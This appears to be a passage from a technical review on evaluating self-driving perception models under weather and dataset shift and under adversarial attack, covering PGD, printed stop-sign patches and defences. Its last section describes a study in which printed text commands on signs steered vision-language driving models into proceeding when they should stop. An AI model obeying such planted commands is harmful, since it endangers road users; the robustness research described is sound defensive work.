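Real shifts are usually mixtures. Snow changes how a street looks and also keeps cyclists at home.

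### Holding out whole cities or seasons

The cheapest test uses existing recordings. Developers remove every drive in one city, or every winter drive, from the training data and train the model on the rest. They then compare its score on the removed drives with its score on ordinary test drives. If the recordings cover several cities, they can repeat this for each one, but five cities give only five examples of how a new city affects the score.

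In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to path prediction, using about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They held out about 15% of the scenes for testing in three ways. The first test set had the scenes with the most background road users, which don't affect what the car should do, and the researchers deleted these road users before testing. The second had the scenes most relevant to the car's safety, and the third had unusual road layouts, mainly long straight corridors. For comparison, they also split the scenes at random. They trained four established predictors and a naive one that used only the car's own past path.

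| Scenes held out | Change in final displacement error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background road users | +21% | −22% |
| Most safety-relevant | +11% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

The figures are averages over the five predictors, relative to scenes like those in training. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path. Of the three shifts, the safety-relevant scenes raised displacement error the least but the collision rate the most, so an evaluator who measured only displacement error would have judged this shift the mildest.

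Percentage changes can also mislead when comparing models. In the safety-relevant scenes, the naive predictor's final error rose by only 3%, from 10.96 m to 11.29 m. The error of Wayformer, one of the established predictors, rose by 11%, from 2.11 m to 2.36 m, but its best guess still ended nearly five times closer to the true position. Navarro and colleagues therefore score each model both against the naive predictor and against its own results on the random split, and the two scores rank the models in almost opposite order. They trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

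Testing on a city left out of the training data shows whether a model has memorised the streets it was trained on. But the same fleet usually recorded that city, with the same sensors and labelling rules, so the test misses the effect of changing either. It also can't cover conditions that nobody recorded, such as a particular winter. Developers often retrain the model on all the data, including the held-out city, before releasing it. The measured score then describes a slightly different model, which is probably worse than the released one.

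### Testing on a second dataset

Testing on another organisation's dataset changes the place, the sensors and the labelling rules at once. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) converted five driving datasets to a common format, trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on each, and tested every version on all five. KITTI, the German dataset, has only clear daytime scenes from around Karlsruhe. The Waymo dataset comes from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On fully visible cars within 30 m in the Waymo scenes, the KITTI-trained detector had an average precision of 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for the detector trained on Waymo.

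Most of this gap arose because the German-trained detector found many of the American cars but drew their boxes too small. When Wang and colleagues corrected the sizes of the detected boxes without moving them, average precision rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. Size matters this much because the matching rule is strict. For example, a detector might draw a box 4.0 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, entirely inside the outline of a car that measures 5.0 by 2.0 by 1.9 m. Seen from above, the overlap is 0.72, which passes the 0.70 threshold. In three dimensions it is 0.57, so the car counts as missed.

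This is partly a concept shift. Lidar hits only the sides of a car facing it, so the detector has to infer the rest from its training, and a similar set of points on a rear bumper tends to belong to a longer car in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe. The researchers resized the cars in the German training scenes to match the American average and trained the detector a little further, which raised its average precision on Waymo to 53.3%. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes instead raised it to 70.9%.

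Since 2020, researchers have tried to isolate the other causes. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Embacher, Holtz and colleagues used a simulator to compare the camera positions of a subcompact car and an SUV. Detectors trained on one vehicle's cameras performed markedly worse with the other's, and the size of the drop depended on the detector's design. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the same problem for lidar, for instance when one vehicle is a car with a single sensor on its roof and the other is a bus with several at its corners.

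Comparisons between real datasets are harder to interpret. In *AutoExpert* (2025), a detector trained on Argoverse 2 did poorly on nuScenes, which the paper attributes to differences in the lidars' range, field of view and point density. But the datasets also come from different cities and use different object classes, and the test doesn't separate these effects. In *UniFlow* (2025), models that estimate how each lidar point moves transferred well between datasets of different density, which is a reason to doubt that density is always the cause. The paper suggests that detection transfers worse because people define object classes differently in each dataset. If one set of labels counts a cyclist as a person and another doesn't, part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from that difference in definitions, so evaluators should reconcile the definitions before they compute any score.

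In the largest study of this kind, *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a path predictor separately on each of 24 datasets and tested each version on the other 23, making 552 pairs. They also trained a second model to summarise each dataset as a distribution, and measured how far apart the distributions were. The rank correlation between this distance and the prediction error was 0.81. The distance isn't symmetrical. Waymo's scenes cover those in nuScenes far better than the reverse (358 against 36,602, where lower is closer), which fits earlier findings that predictors trained on Waymo do better on nuScenes than predictors trained on nuScenes do on Waymo.

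A developer could therefore estimate in advance in which cities a predictor will perform poorly. The correlation may overstate how well this works, though, because Westny and colleagues measured error in metres, which tends to be larger wherever traffic is fast, even for a predictor trained there. The ratio of average speeds in the two datasets alone had a correlation of 0.62 with the error.

Testing on a second dataset catches failures that testing on a developer's own recordings would miss, but it rarely identifies the cause. It also can't establish how accurate the component will be where the car will operate, unless the dataset includes recordings from that place.

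### Adding synthetic corruptions

Software can also add fog, snow, blur or noise to existing test images. Each altered image keeps its original label and can be compared with the unaltered version, so any change in the score must come from the corruption. This method isolates a cause more cleanly than any other procedure described here.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned this into a standard test for detectors and released software that can corrupt any image. They found that detectors were much less accurate on corrupted images. Later tests cover more sensors, such as KITTI-C, which has 27 types of corruption for camera and lidar data. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses weather types from KITTI-C that come in five levels of severity. Researchers can also check their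 results against real fog with the DENSE dataset, which has about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and another 1,500 from a fog chamber.

The usual summary is an average over all severities. This average is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on any real road, because no road has light, moderate and extreme fog equally often. A score for each severity is more informative because it shows the level at which the component starts to fail.

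Synthetic weather also leaves out much of what real weather does. Snow added to a July photograph doesn't cover the lane lines in slush, put pedestrians in heavy coats or make other drivers brake earlier. A developer who trains on the same artificial fog that the test uses may get a good score without much improvement in real fog. Training results suggest that synthetic weather is useful but incomplete. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), adding synthetic snow to the training data improved a lidar detector's results in snow, and it helped most when combined with real snow scans.

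### Running the model on fleet data without letting it steer

In shadow mode, a new component runs in cars on the road, but its outputs go only to a log while a human driver or the existing software keeps control. The inputs come from real traffic in the conditions the fleet encounters, including ones that nobody thought to test.

The difficulty is that live traffic comes without labels. A fleet records far too many frames for people to label, so cars usually upload selected ones, such as those in which the new model disagrees with the old one. The error rate among these frames says little about overall accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 1% of frames and reviewers find that the new model is wrong in 30% of those. They also label a random sample of the remaining 99% and find errors in 0.5%. The overall error rate is

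$$0.01\times 30\%+0.99\times 0.5\%\approx 0.8\%$$

More than 60% of the new model's errors are in frames where the two models agreed. A fleet that uploaded only disagreements would miss these errors, so the cars also need to upload a random sample of frames.

Path prediction is easier to score because the other road user's actual path is known a few seconds later. But shadow mode can't show how people would react to a car steered by the new model. It also only records the conditions the fleet drives in, so if drivers stay at home in heavy snow, the log will contain little of it. Data on rare conditions takes a long time to accumulate in any case, which is one reason European rules provide for collecting data from automated vehicles after approval.

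### From clear daylight to fog, rain, snow and night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, changed both the dataset and the weather between training and testing. They trained five camera-based detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from Berkeley's BDD100K dataset, then tested the detectors, with no further training, on 3,134 images of real fog, rain, snow and night from ETH Zurich's ACDC dataset. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is built on a transformer. The scores below are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.50, averaged equally over cars, buses, trucks and people. Some are recalculated from the published results for each class.

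| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.316 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.256 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.278 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.104 |

YOLO11m and YOLOv8m ranked first and second in every condition, though they were practically tied at night, and DETR was always last. Only the middle of the ranking changed. Faster R-CNN was less accurate than YOLOv8n in clear weather and fog but more accurate in rain, in snow and at night. A buyer choosing between those two by clear-weather score would therefore have picked YOLOv8n, the less accurate model for a rainy city.

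Mahin and colleagues also divide each detector's average score over the four ACDC conditions by its clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN has the highest ratio, 0.80 against 0.75 for YOLO11m, but YOLO11m scored higher in every condition. Like the naive path predictor, Faster R-CNN kept a larger share of a lower score, which doesn't make it the better detector in the rain.

Three of the five detectors did better in fog than in clear weather, and all five did better on buses, although fog is very unlikely to make buses easier to see. The fog images contain only 23 buses, so chance may explain part of this, and the change of dataset may explain the rest. The researchers used only ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images and ran no clear-weather test on that dataset, so they could not separate the effect of the weather from that of different streets, cameras and labellers. Their design therefore does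 not isolate the loss due to environmental change, although they describe it as doing so. If the ACDC scenes are easier than those in BDD100K, fog does more harm than it appears to from the table.

At night, YOLO11m's average score fell by 54%, but the drop was 22% for cars, 35% for people and 91% for trucks. The night images contain just 22 trucks and 57 buses, and these 79 vehicles determine half of the average. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks. The results for cars are much more reliable because the images contain 2,000 of them. Small test sets are a common problem in this field. Foggy Driving, another collection of real fog scenes, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

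The same paper points out that mAP doesn't measure how many objects a detector misses at the one confidence threshold the car will use. In the night test, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, which means it missed nearly two thirds of them. Its precision barely changed (75% to 74%), so the share of false alarms among its detections would not have revealed the drop in recall.

### How the mix of weather sets the score

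Suppose a sign classifier gets 95% of signs right in clear weather, 80% in rain and 50% in fog at night. Its overall benign accuracy is the average of these figures, with each condition $c$ weighted by its share $w_c$ of the test cases:

$$A=\sum_c w_c A_c$$

In a dry city, 90% of the signs might appear in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in night fog, which gives an overall accuracy of 92.9%. On a wet coast with a mix of 60%, 30% and 10%, overall accuracy is 86%. The same classifier's error rate is almost twice as high on the coast (14%) as in the city (7.1%).

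The mix of conditions can also change which of two models appears more accurate. A second classifier might score 94% in clear weather, 85% in rain and 70% in night fog.

| Test mix (clear / rain / night fog) | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 86.0% | 88.9% |

The first classifier is slightly more accurate in the dry city and clearly less accurate on the coast, and both results are correct. A benign accuracy therefore means little unless the evaluator states where and when the test cases were recorded, with which sensors, and what share came from each condition. If the evaluator also publishes a separate score for each condition, readers can weight the scores by how often each condition occurs on their own roads. This works only as long as conditions within each category stay similar, because "rain" covers both drizzle and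 a cloudburst.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and restricting where the car drives

A second model can monitor the inputs and warn when they look unlike the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests such a monitor for path prediction on two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and on rain, sleet and snow. It also tests whether the monitor detects left turns, right turns and fast driving after these were removed from the training data. The paper reports the AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar scene as stranger than a random familiar one. Like mAP, this figure covers all thresholds and doesn't measure how many bad predictions would get through at the threshold in use.

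A monitor added to the first classifier on the wet coast might flag 80% of the night-fog images and, by mistake, 5% of all the others. Out of 1,000 images, it would flag 125. The classifier would get about 780 of the remaining 875 right, an accuracy of 89%, compared with 86% on all 1,000 without the monitor. The monitor would have removed about 45 wrong answers and 80 right ones. The classifier would be no better at reading signs in fog, and the car would still have to handle the flagged images. The 89% score is therefore incomplete without the share of images it covers, here 87.5%.

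A monitor of this kind can't detect some shifts. The British speed sign looks just like the French one, so the image wouldn't trigger a warning. A well-calibrated detector, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, doesn't solve the problem either. Mahin and colleagues found that the YOLO models stayed well calibrated in bad weather, but they measured this on the boxes the models drew, which leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed, since a missed pedestrian has no box or confidence score.

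The alternative is to keep the car out of conditions it handles badly. Engineers call the roads, weather, times and speeds in which a car is permitted to drive its operational design domain. If the developer bars a car using the first classifier from driving in fog at night, accuracy rises from 92.9% to 93.8% in the dry city and from 86% to 90% on the coast, but only because the measurement no longer includes the hardest cases.

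Restricting where and when a car drives narrows what the measurement covers but can make it more trustworthy. A developer who limits a car to one district in daylight can record every street there in every season and test on a fair sample of what the car will meet, which nobody can do for a whole continent. The car must still detect when it is leaving its domain, for example when fog forms halfway through a trip. The limits also do not keep out jaywalkers, ambulances or people in unusual clothing. Fernández Llorca et al. warn that developers could tune a system to the standard dummies used on test tracks, and that it might then fail to react to real pedestrians who look different.

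They also report that newer European rules set requirements for a range of operating conditions instead of a few fixed tests, and let authorities retest production vehicles against them. For a car with a restricted domain, the test cases should cover the whole domain, including its edges, such as dusk and light fog. The published score should include the domain's limits and how often the car had to refuse a trip or cut one short.

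## Measuring adversarial accuracy when inputs are altered

An evaluator can estimate benign accuracy by sampling traffic, but random samples seldom include the inputs that an attacker would choose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. To measure adversarial accuracy under evasion, the evaluator has to search for failures deliberately. The evaluator states a threat model, chooses attacks that fit it, runs every attack on every test case, and counts a case as correct only if the component gets it right under all of them.

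### Stating the threat model

In a threat model, the attacker's goal determines which errors count. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about protecting object detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or draws its box in the wrong place. It leaves out attacks that create phantom objects, so a detector could do well in the paper's tests and still report stop signs that aren't there.

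The attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows how any defence works, which is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A developer may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Wu and colleagues' defence draws new random numbers as the car drives, and they hide only these numbers from their strongest attacker.

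Fernández Llorca et al. found no consensus on what someone attacking a car can change, and studies of driving systems assume very different attackers. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who has taken over one of the car's electronic control units and can replace the camera's images. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) assumes one who can't query the model but can blur the camera image with sound waves, distort it with electromagnetic interference, or add faint ghost objects to it. Wu and colleagues rule out any change to the digital image and allow only visible patterns on or near an object. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who shows the car a printed sign, has tested wordings on the same model beforehand, and knows the developer's instructions to it.

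No formula converts a score from one of these studies into a score from another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

### Limits on how far an image may change

Most research on image classifiers limits the attacker with one of three measures of distance. Write $\delta$ for the change to the image and $\delta_j$ for the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

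$$\|\delta\|_0=\text{number of } j \text{ with } \delta_j\neq 0\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$$

An L0 limit caps how many values the attacker may change, an L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, and an L-infinity limit caps the change to any single value. (Some papers count whole pixels for L0.) A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. Two changes to it come out very differently:

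| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every value by 8/255 | 49,152 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| Turn 5% of the image from black to white | about 2,460 | 49.6 | 1 |

A slight change spread across an image is hard to see, while a large change confined to a small area looks like a sticker. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows only the slight change, and an L0 budget of 2,500 allows only the sticker-like one. An L2 budget of 50 allows both, but it also lets the attacker shift every value in the image by more than a fifth of the full range.

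None of these limits fits a road scene well. A sticker that covers 2,500 pixels when the car is 5 m away covers about 25 at 50 m, so a single L0 budget can't describe it. A shadow across a stop sign exceeds any small L-infinity budget, although drivers can still read the sign. The L-infinity budget also permits changes to every pixel of the sky, which an attacker on the pavement can't make.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts that these budgets match real threats poorly. It argues that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models, but that one which passes may still fail under those. That makes the budgets useful for finding weak components early. But an adversarial accuracy of 20% under an L-infinity budget doesn't predict how often the component would misread stop signs with stickers on them.

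### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for an L-infinity budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as a general test of robustness. PGD needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the model's error. It changes the image in small steps:

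$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

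Suppose one colour value starts at 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so it must stay between 112 and 128. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient is positive and the step size is 2, the first step moves the value to 127. A second step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. Each step updates every other value in the image in the same way.

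An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large as the whole budget. It is quick but often misses errors, because the gradient changes with the image and the best direction at the start may not stay best. For other tasks, the evaluator uses a different loss. An attack on a steering model can increase the squared error of the angle, and an attack on a detector can reduce its confidence that a pedestrian is present.

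PGD may stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though another image within the allowed perturbation has a higher loss. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not carry over to the much larger images from a car's camera.

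PGD is still a common test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked each clothing image in the test from three random starting points, taking 20 steps from each, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. On 1,000 images, those settings require 60,000 gradient calculations. Durgule also recorded how the loss rose during the attacks and found that the average curves looked similar for models with substantially different adversarial accuracies. Measuring adversarial accuracy therefore requires counting the images that the model still labels correctly, even when the loss curve is smooth.

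### Counting only the cases that survive every attack

Different attacks break different images, so evaluators should run several. Suppose a sign classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right before any attack. One attack breaks 500 of them, leaving 450 right, or 45%. Another breaks 450 and leaves 50%. Together they break 620, so the classifier survives both attacks on only 330 images:

| Before the attacks | First attack | Second attack | Images |
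|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 330 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 170 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 330 |
| Wrong | Counts as wrong | Counts as wrong | 50 |

Adversarial accuracy under these two attacks is 33%. Neither 45% nor the average of the two scores, 47.5%, is correct, because an attacker with both methods would use whichever worked on each sign. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attacks, including "no change", and $a(x_i)$ for the image that attack $a$ produces:

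$$A_{\text{measured}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

The combined score can't be calculated from the two separate scores. If the second attack had broken only images that the first also broke, the combined score would have been 45%. If the two had broken entirely different images, all 950 would have failed and the score would have been zero. An evaluator therefore has to keep each attack's result for each image.

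This count also prevents a common dispute between developers over whose model is more robust when one resists attack A better and the other resists attack B better. Developers can run both attacks on both models and count the cases each model gets right under both attacks, which gives each model a single comparable score.

### Upper and lower limits on the true score

The 33% in the example is an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy for those 1,000 images, because a third attack could break some of the remaining 330.

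Certified accuracy is the share of test cases for which there is a proof that the component stays correct under every change within the budget. It gives a lower bound on the true score. One method calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce if every colour value varied across its allowed range. Suppose the network's final score for "stop" must lie between 4 and 9, and its score for every other label between 1 and 3. The network then always chooses "stop", and the image is certified. If the ranges were 2 to 9 and 1 to 5, the proof would fail. The image might still be safe, since the lowest score for "stop" and the highest score for another label might never occur together.

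$$A_{\text{certified}}\le A_{\text{true}}\le A_{\text{measured}}$$

If the proof covers 210 of the 1,000 images, the true adversarial accuracy lies between 21% and 33%. The other 120 images that survived both attacks remain undecided until someone finds a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

Certified accuracy is proven only for the tested images, so the score for new signs is still subject to sampling error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that proofs usually required specially designed networks, and that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness. A certificate for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 also does not cover a sticker, which changes some pixel values by much more.

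### How weak attacks inflate the score

Attacks often perform poorly against defences that hide the gradient, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before the classifier sees the image. A tiny change to a value usually leaves its rounded version the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. PGD barely alters the image, and the evaluator counts the defence as successful, even though larger changes within the budget may still fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then apply it when checking the result.

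*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists many checks that reveal such failures. The most useful ones compare attacks whose order of strength the evaluator knows in advance:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The score hardly changes |
| Start from at least ten random points | The score hardly changes |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many small steps break more images |
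| Compare PGD with random noise of the same size | PGD breaks more images |
| Compare PGD with attacks that use no gradients | PGD breaks more images |
| Enlarge the budget | The score keeps falling, eventually to guessing level or below |

In the last check, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing once the L-infinity budget reaches 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image solid grey. If the measured accuracy is still well above that level, the attack isn't working.

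These checks don't replace an attack adapted to the defence. A new defence may stop standard attacks that worked well on earlier models, yet an attacker could get around it with a small change. An evaluator should work out how the defence blocks the attack and change the attack accordingly. Testing a model only with the attack its developers trained it on is also risky, because the model may have learned to resist little else.

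In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two driving tasks, and the results for one, stop sign detection, appear to fail two of these checks. They attacked a YOLOv8 detector with random noise, FGSM, and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The detector's mAP was 70% under random noise, 73% under FGSM and 95% under Auto-PGD, and its recall was 63%, 61% and 89% respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has little effect when a detector has only one class to find. It is more likely that their version of Auto-PGD was poorly suited to the detector, or that the noise made larger changes to the images. If the noise was within the budget, an attacker could have used it instead, so the detector's adversarial mAP is at most 70%.

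On the other task, the same attacks ranked as expected. Chen and colleagues altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded videos and measured how much this changed OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that vehicle. For vehicles within 20 m, the average change was 0.3 m for noise, 18 m for FGSM and 34 m for Auto-PGD. At 20 to 40 m, Auto-PGD changed the estimate by only 8 m, perhaps because a distant vehicle takes up less of the image.

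Some of the averages for this task are negative, so errors in opposite directions evidently cancel, and an average near zero doesn't prove that the individual errors were small. The results for a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image show why evaluators should test the whole range of distances. For vehicles within 20 m, it reduced the average error under Auto-PGD from 34 m to 5 m, but for vehicles 60 to 80 m away, it changed the average error under plain noise from 0.1 m to −24 m.

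Wu and colleagues tested an existing defence that finds and removes suspicious patches, and it worked against one attack but hardly at all against a similar one. It cut the attack success rate from 59% to 12% for a square patch on images of people, but only from 69% to 64% for a rectangular patch. Testing the defence with square patches alone would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, randomly generates up to ten slightly different detectors and gives each one the image with its pixels shuffled differently. It then merges their results with those of the original detector. A patch designed for the original detector succeeded on 72.8% of stop sign images without the defence and 19.5% with it. Wu and colleagues then adapted the attack by designing patches to fool several generated detectors at once. The best patch succeeded on 25.7% of images with two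 detectors, and the success rates with ten were between 15% and 18%.

Wu and colleagues read this as evidence that AdROD makes patches harder to design. That may be true, but an attacker who knows more can always use the simpler patch, so extra knowledge should never reduce the success rate. The patches designed for ten detectors also succeeded only 22% to 33% of the time against the undefended detector, which suggests that the search hadn't found good patches. The success rate against AdROD is therefore at least 25.7%, and it would probably be higher if a sign counted as broken whenever any of the patches fooled the system.

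### Early tests on steering models

Chernikova and colleagues tested two networks that steer from a camera image, using 33,608 frames from a public competition. They first simplified the task to choosing left, straight or right. Benign accuracy was 90% for the Epoch network and 86% for the other, which follows a design by Nvidia. They then made 600 attacks by altering each of 300 images twice, once to try to produce each wrong direction.

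All the attacks on Epoch succeeded within an L2 distance of 0.82. Spread evenly over a 128 by 128 colour image, a change of that size alters each colour value by less than one step on a scale of 255. Attacks on the Nvidia design needed distances of up to 121.01 to succeed every time, and the researchers suggest that the design's greater complexity made it more robust. But if colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 111 is enough to turn any image of this size solid grey, yet the researchers describe the altered images as very similar to the originals. Either a few images needed very large changes or the two networks used different scales, so the ratio between the two distances is weak evidence about their robustness.

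They also attacked Epoch's prediction of the exact angle in 100 images. The squared error rose 69-fold in the worst case, a figure that the paper's summary highlights. The median increase was 2.4-fold, or about 1.6-fold in the error itself. Such ratios can also be high because the original error was close to zero. In one example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25° to −2.25°.

In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran five attacks on three steering networks. No natural threshold separates a right steering angle from a wrong one, so they counted an attack as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, about three times the networks' typical error. They measured the movement from the original prediction, not the true angle, so a change that large would count as a success even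 if it improved the steering.

With white-box access, four of the attacks succeeded about 98% of the time. The fifth, a multi-step version of FGSM, succeeded 36% of the time. The settings probably explain much of the difference. The fifth attack took five steps with a control parameter of 0.01, while one of the other four could shift colour values by up to 0.3. An evaluator who had run only the weakest attack would have concluded that attacks on the networks usually failed.

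Black-box attacks succeeded only about 4% of the time, and Deng and colleagues advised developers to keep their models confidential. That advice may give false comfort, because a low black-box success rate can also mean that the attacker made little effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries to work. Burbano and colleagues later reached success rates above 80% on a different kind of driving model without access to its internals.

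### Printed patches at different distances

A patch on a real sign has to work while the car approaches, as its size, angle and brightness change from frame to frame. Researchers therefore design it to succeed on average over many simulated views. Write $t$ for one combination of distance, angle and light, $T$ for the range of combinations, and $t(x,\delta)$ for the scene as the camera would record it with patch $\delta$ in place:

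$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\bigl[L\bigl(f(t(x,\delta)),y\bigr)\bigr]$$

At each step, software draws the patch into a batch of random views, averages the gradients and adjusts the patch. The designer may also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce. The choice of views affects the result. Some attacks sample all sign sizes equally often, and others take the sizes from recordings of real approaches to signs.

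Burbano and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging in a simulated task where a drone picks a safe roof to land on. A sign designed for a single view worked on 84% of the views used for design but only 48% of new ones. Signs designed for several views worked on 73% of the design views and 71% of new ones. A single-view sign suits an attacker who knows exactly what the camera will see, but attackers hardly ever know this on a road.

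Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 m and 12 m, where the camera couldn't resolve its pattern. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 m and 8 m, in all frames between 8 m and 4 m, and in 46% of frames within 4 m. Wu and colleagues attribute the final drop to having used few such close views when designing the patch.

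Weighting every metre of the approach equally gives an average success rate of about 45%. This average hides the fact that the detector always failed on one stretch and always worked on another. Whether the failures matter depends on where the car has to start braking, so physical tests should report results by distance, and preferably by angle and light as well.

With AdROD running continuously, the average attack success rate outdoors was 2.5%. With a faster version, which switches on the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, the rate was 5.8%. The defence was much less effective in a third-party security challenge, where a different, wide-view camera recorded a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames without the defence, and in between 22% and 34% with it.

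The published rates from the challenge are consistent with one patch appearing in 29 frames and the other in 32, or with multiples of those numbers, but the sample was probably small. Frames from a single drive also aren't independent, so the test gives only a rough estimate. It still shows that one defence can allow an attack success rate of 2.5% in one outdoor test and more than ten times that in another. Wu and colleagues also appear to have run their adaptive attacks only on stored images, so their results don't show how well a patch designed to defeat AdROD would work on a real road.

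### Printed text and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and written instructions as input and responds in text. Because the model can read, an attacker may be able to influence it with a command written on a sign. Limits on pixel changes are irrelevant to this attack because the attacker does not try to hide the text.

Burbano and colleagues studied this with DriveLM, a system that prompts a model with a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. They used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B. In a typical scene, the car is waiting while pedestrians cross, and the attacker wants it to drive on or turn. The researchers first used another language model to generate short commands, then searched for the best combination of command, letter colour and background colour, using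 only the target model's answers.

They also printed the resulting signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked its way, so the correct answer was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model's output was to proceed. The researchers photographed the scene in different light and with the vehicles and signs in different positions.

| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without attack | Attacker's answer with attack |
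|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The figures without an attack are essential because these models sometimes give the attacker's answer anyway, and may answer the same question differently each time. For InternVL in DriveLM, the success rate with the sign was 51%, only 18 percentage points higher than the rate without it. The success rate here also includes images that the model would have got wrong without the sign, so the usual conversion to adversarial accuracy doesn't apply. In the robot test, every "proceed" was an error, so GPT-4o was right in at most 12% of photographs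 with the sign on the vehicle ahead and at most 96% without it.

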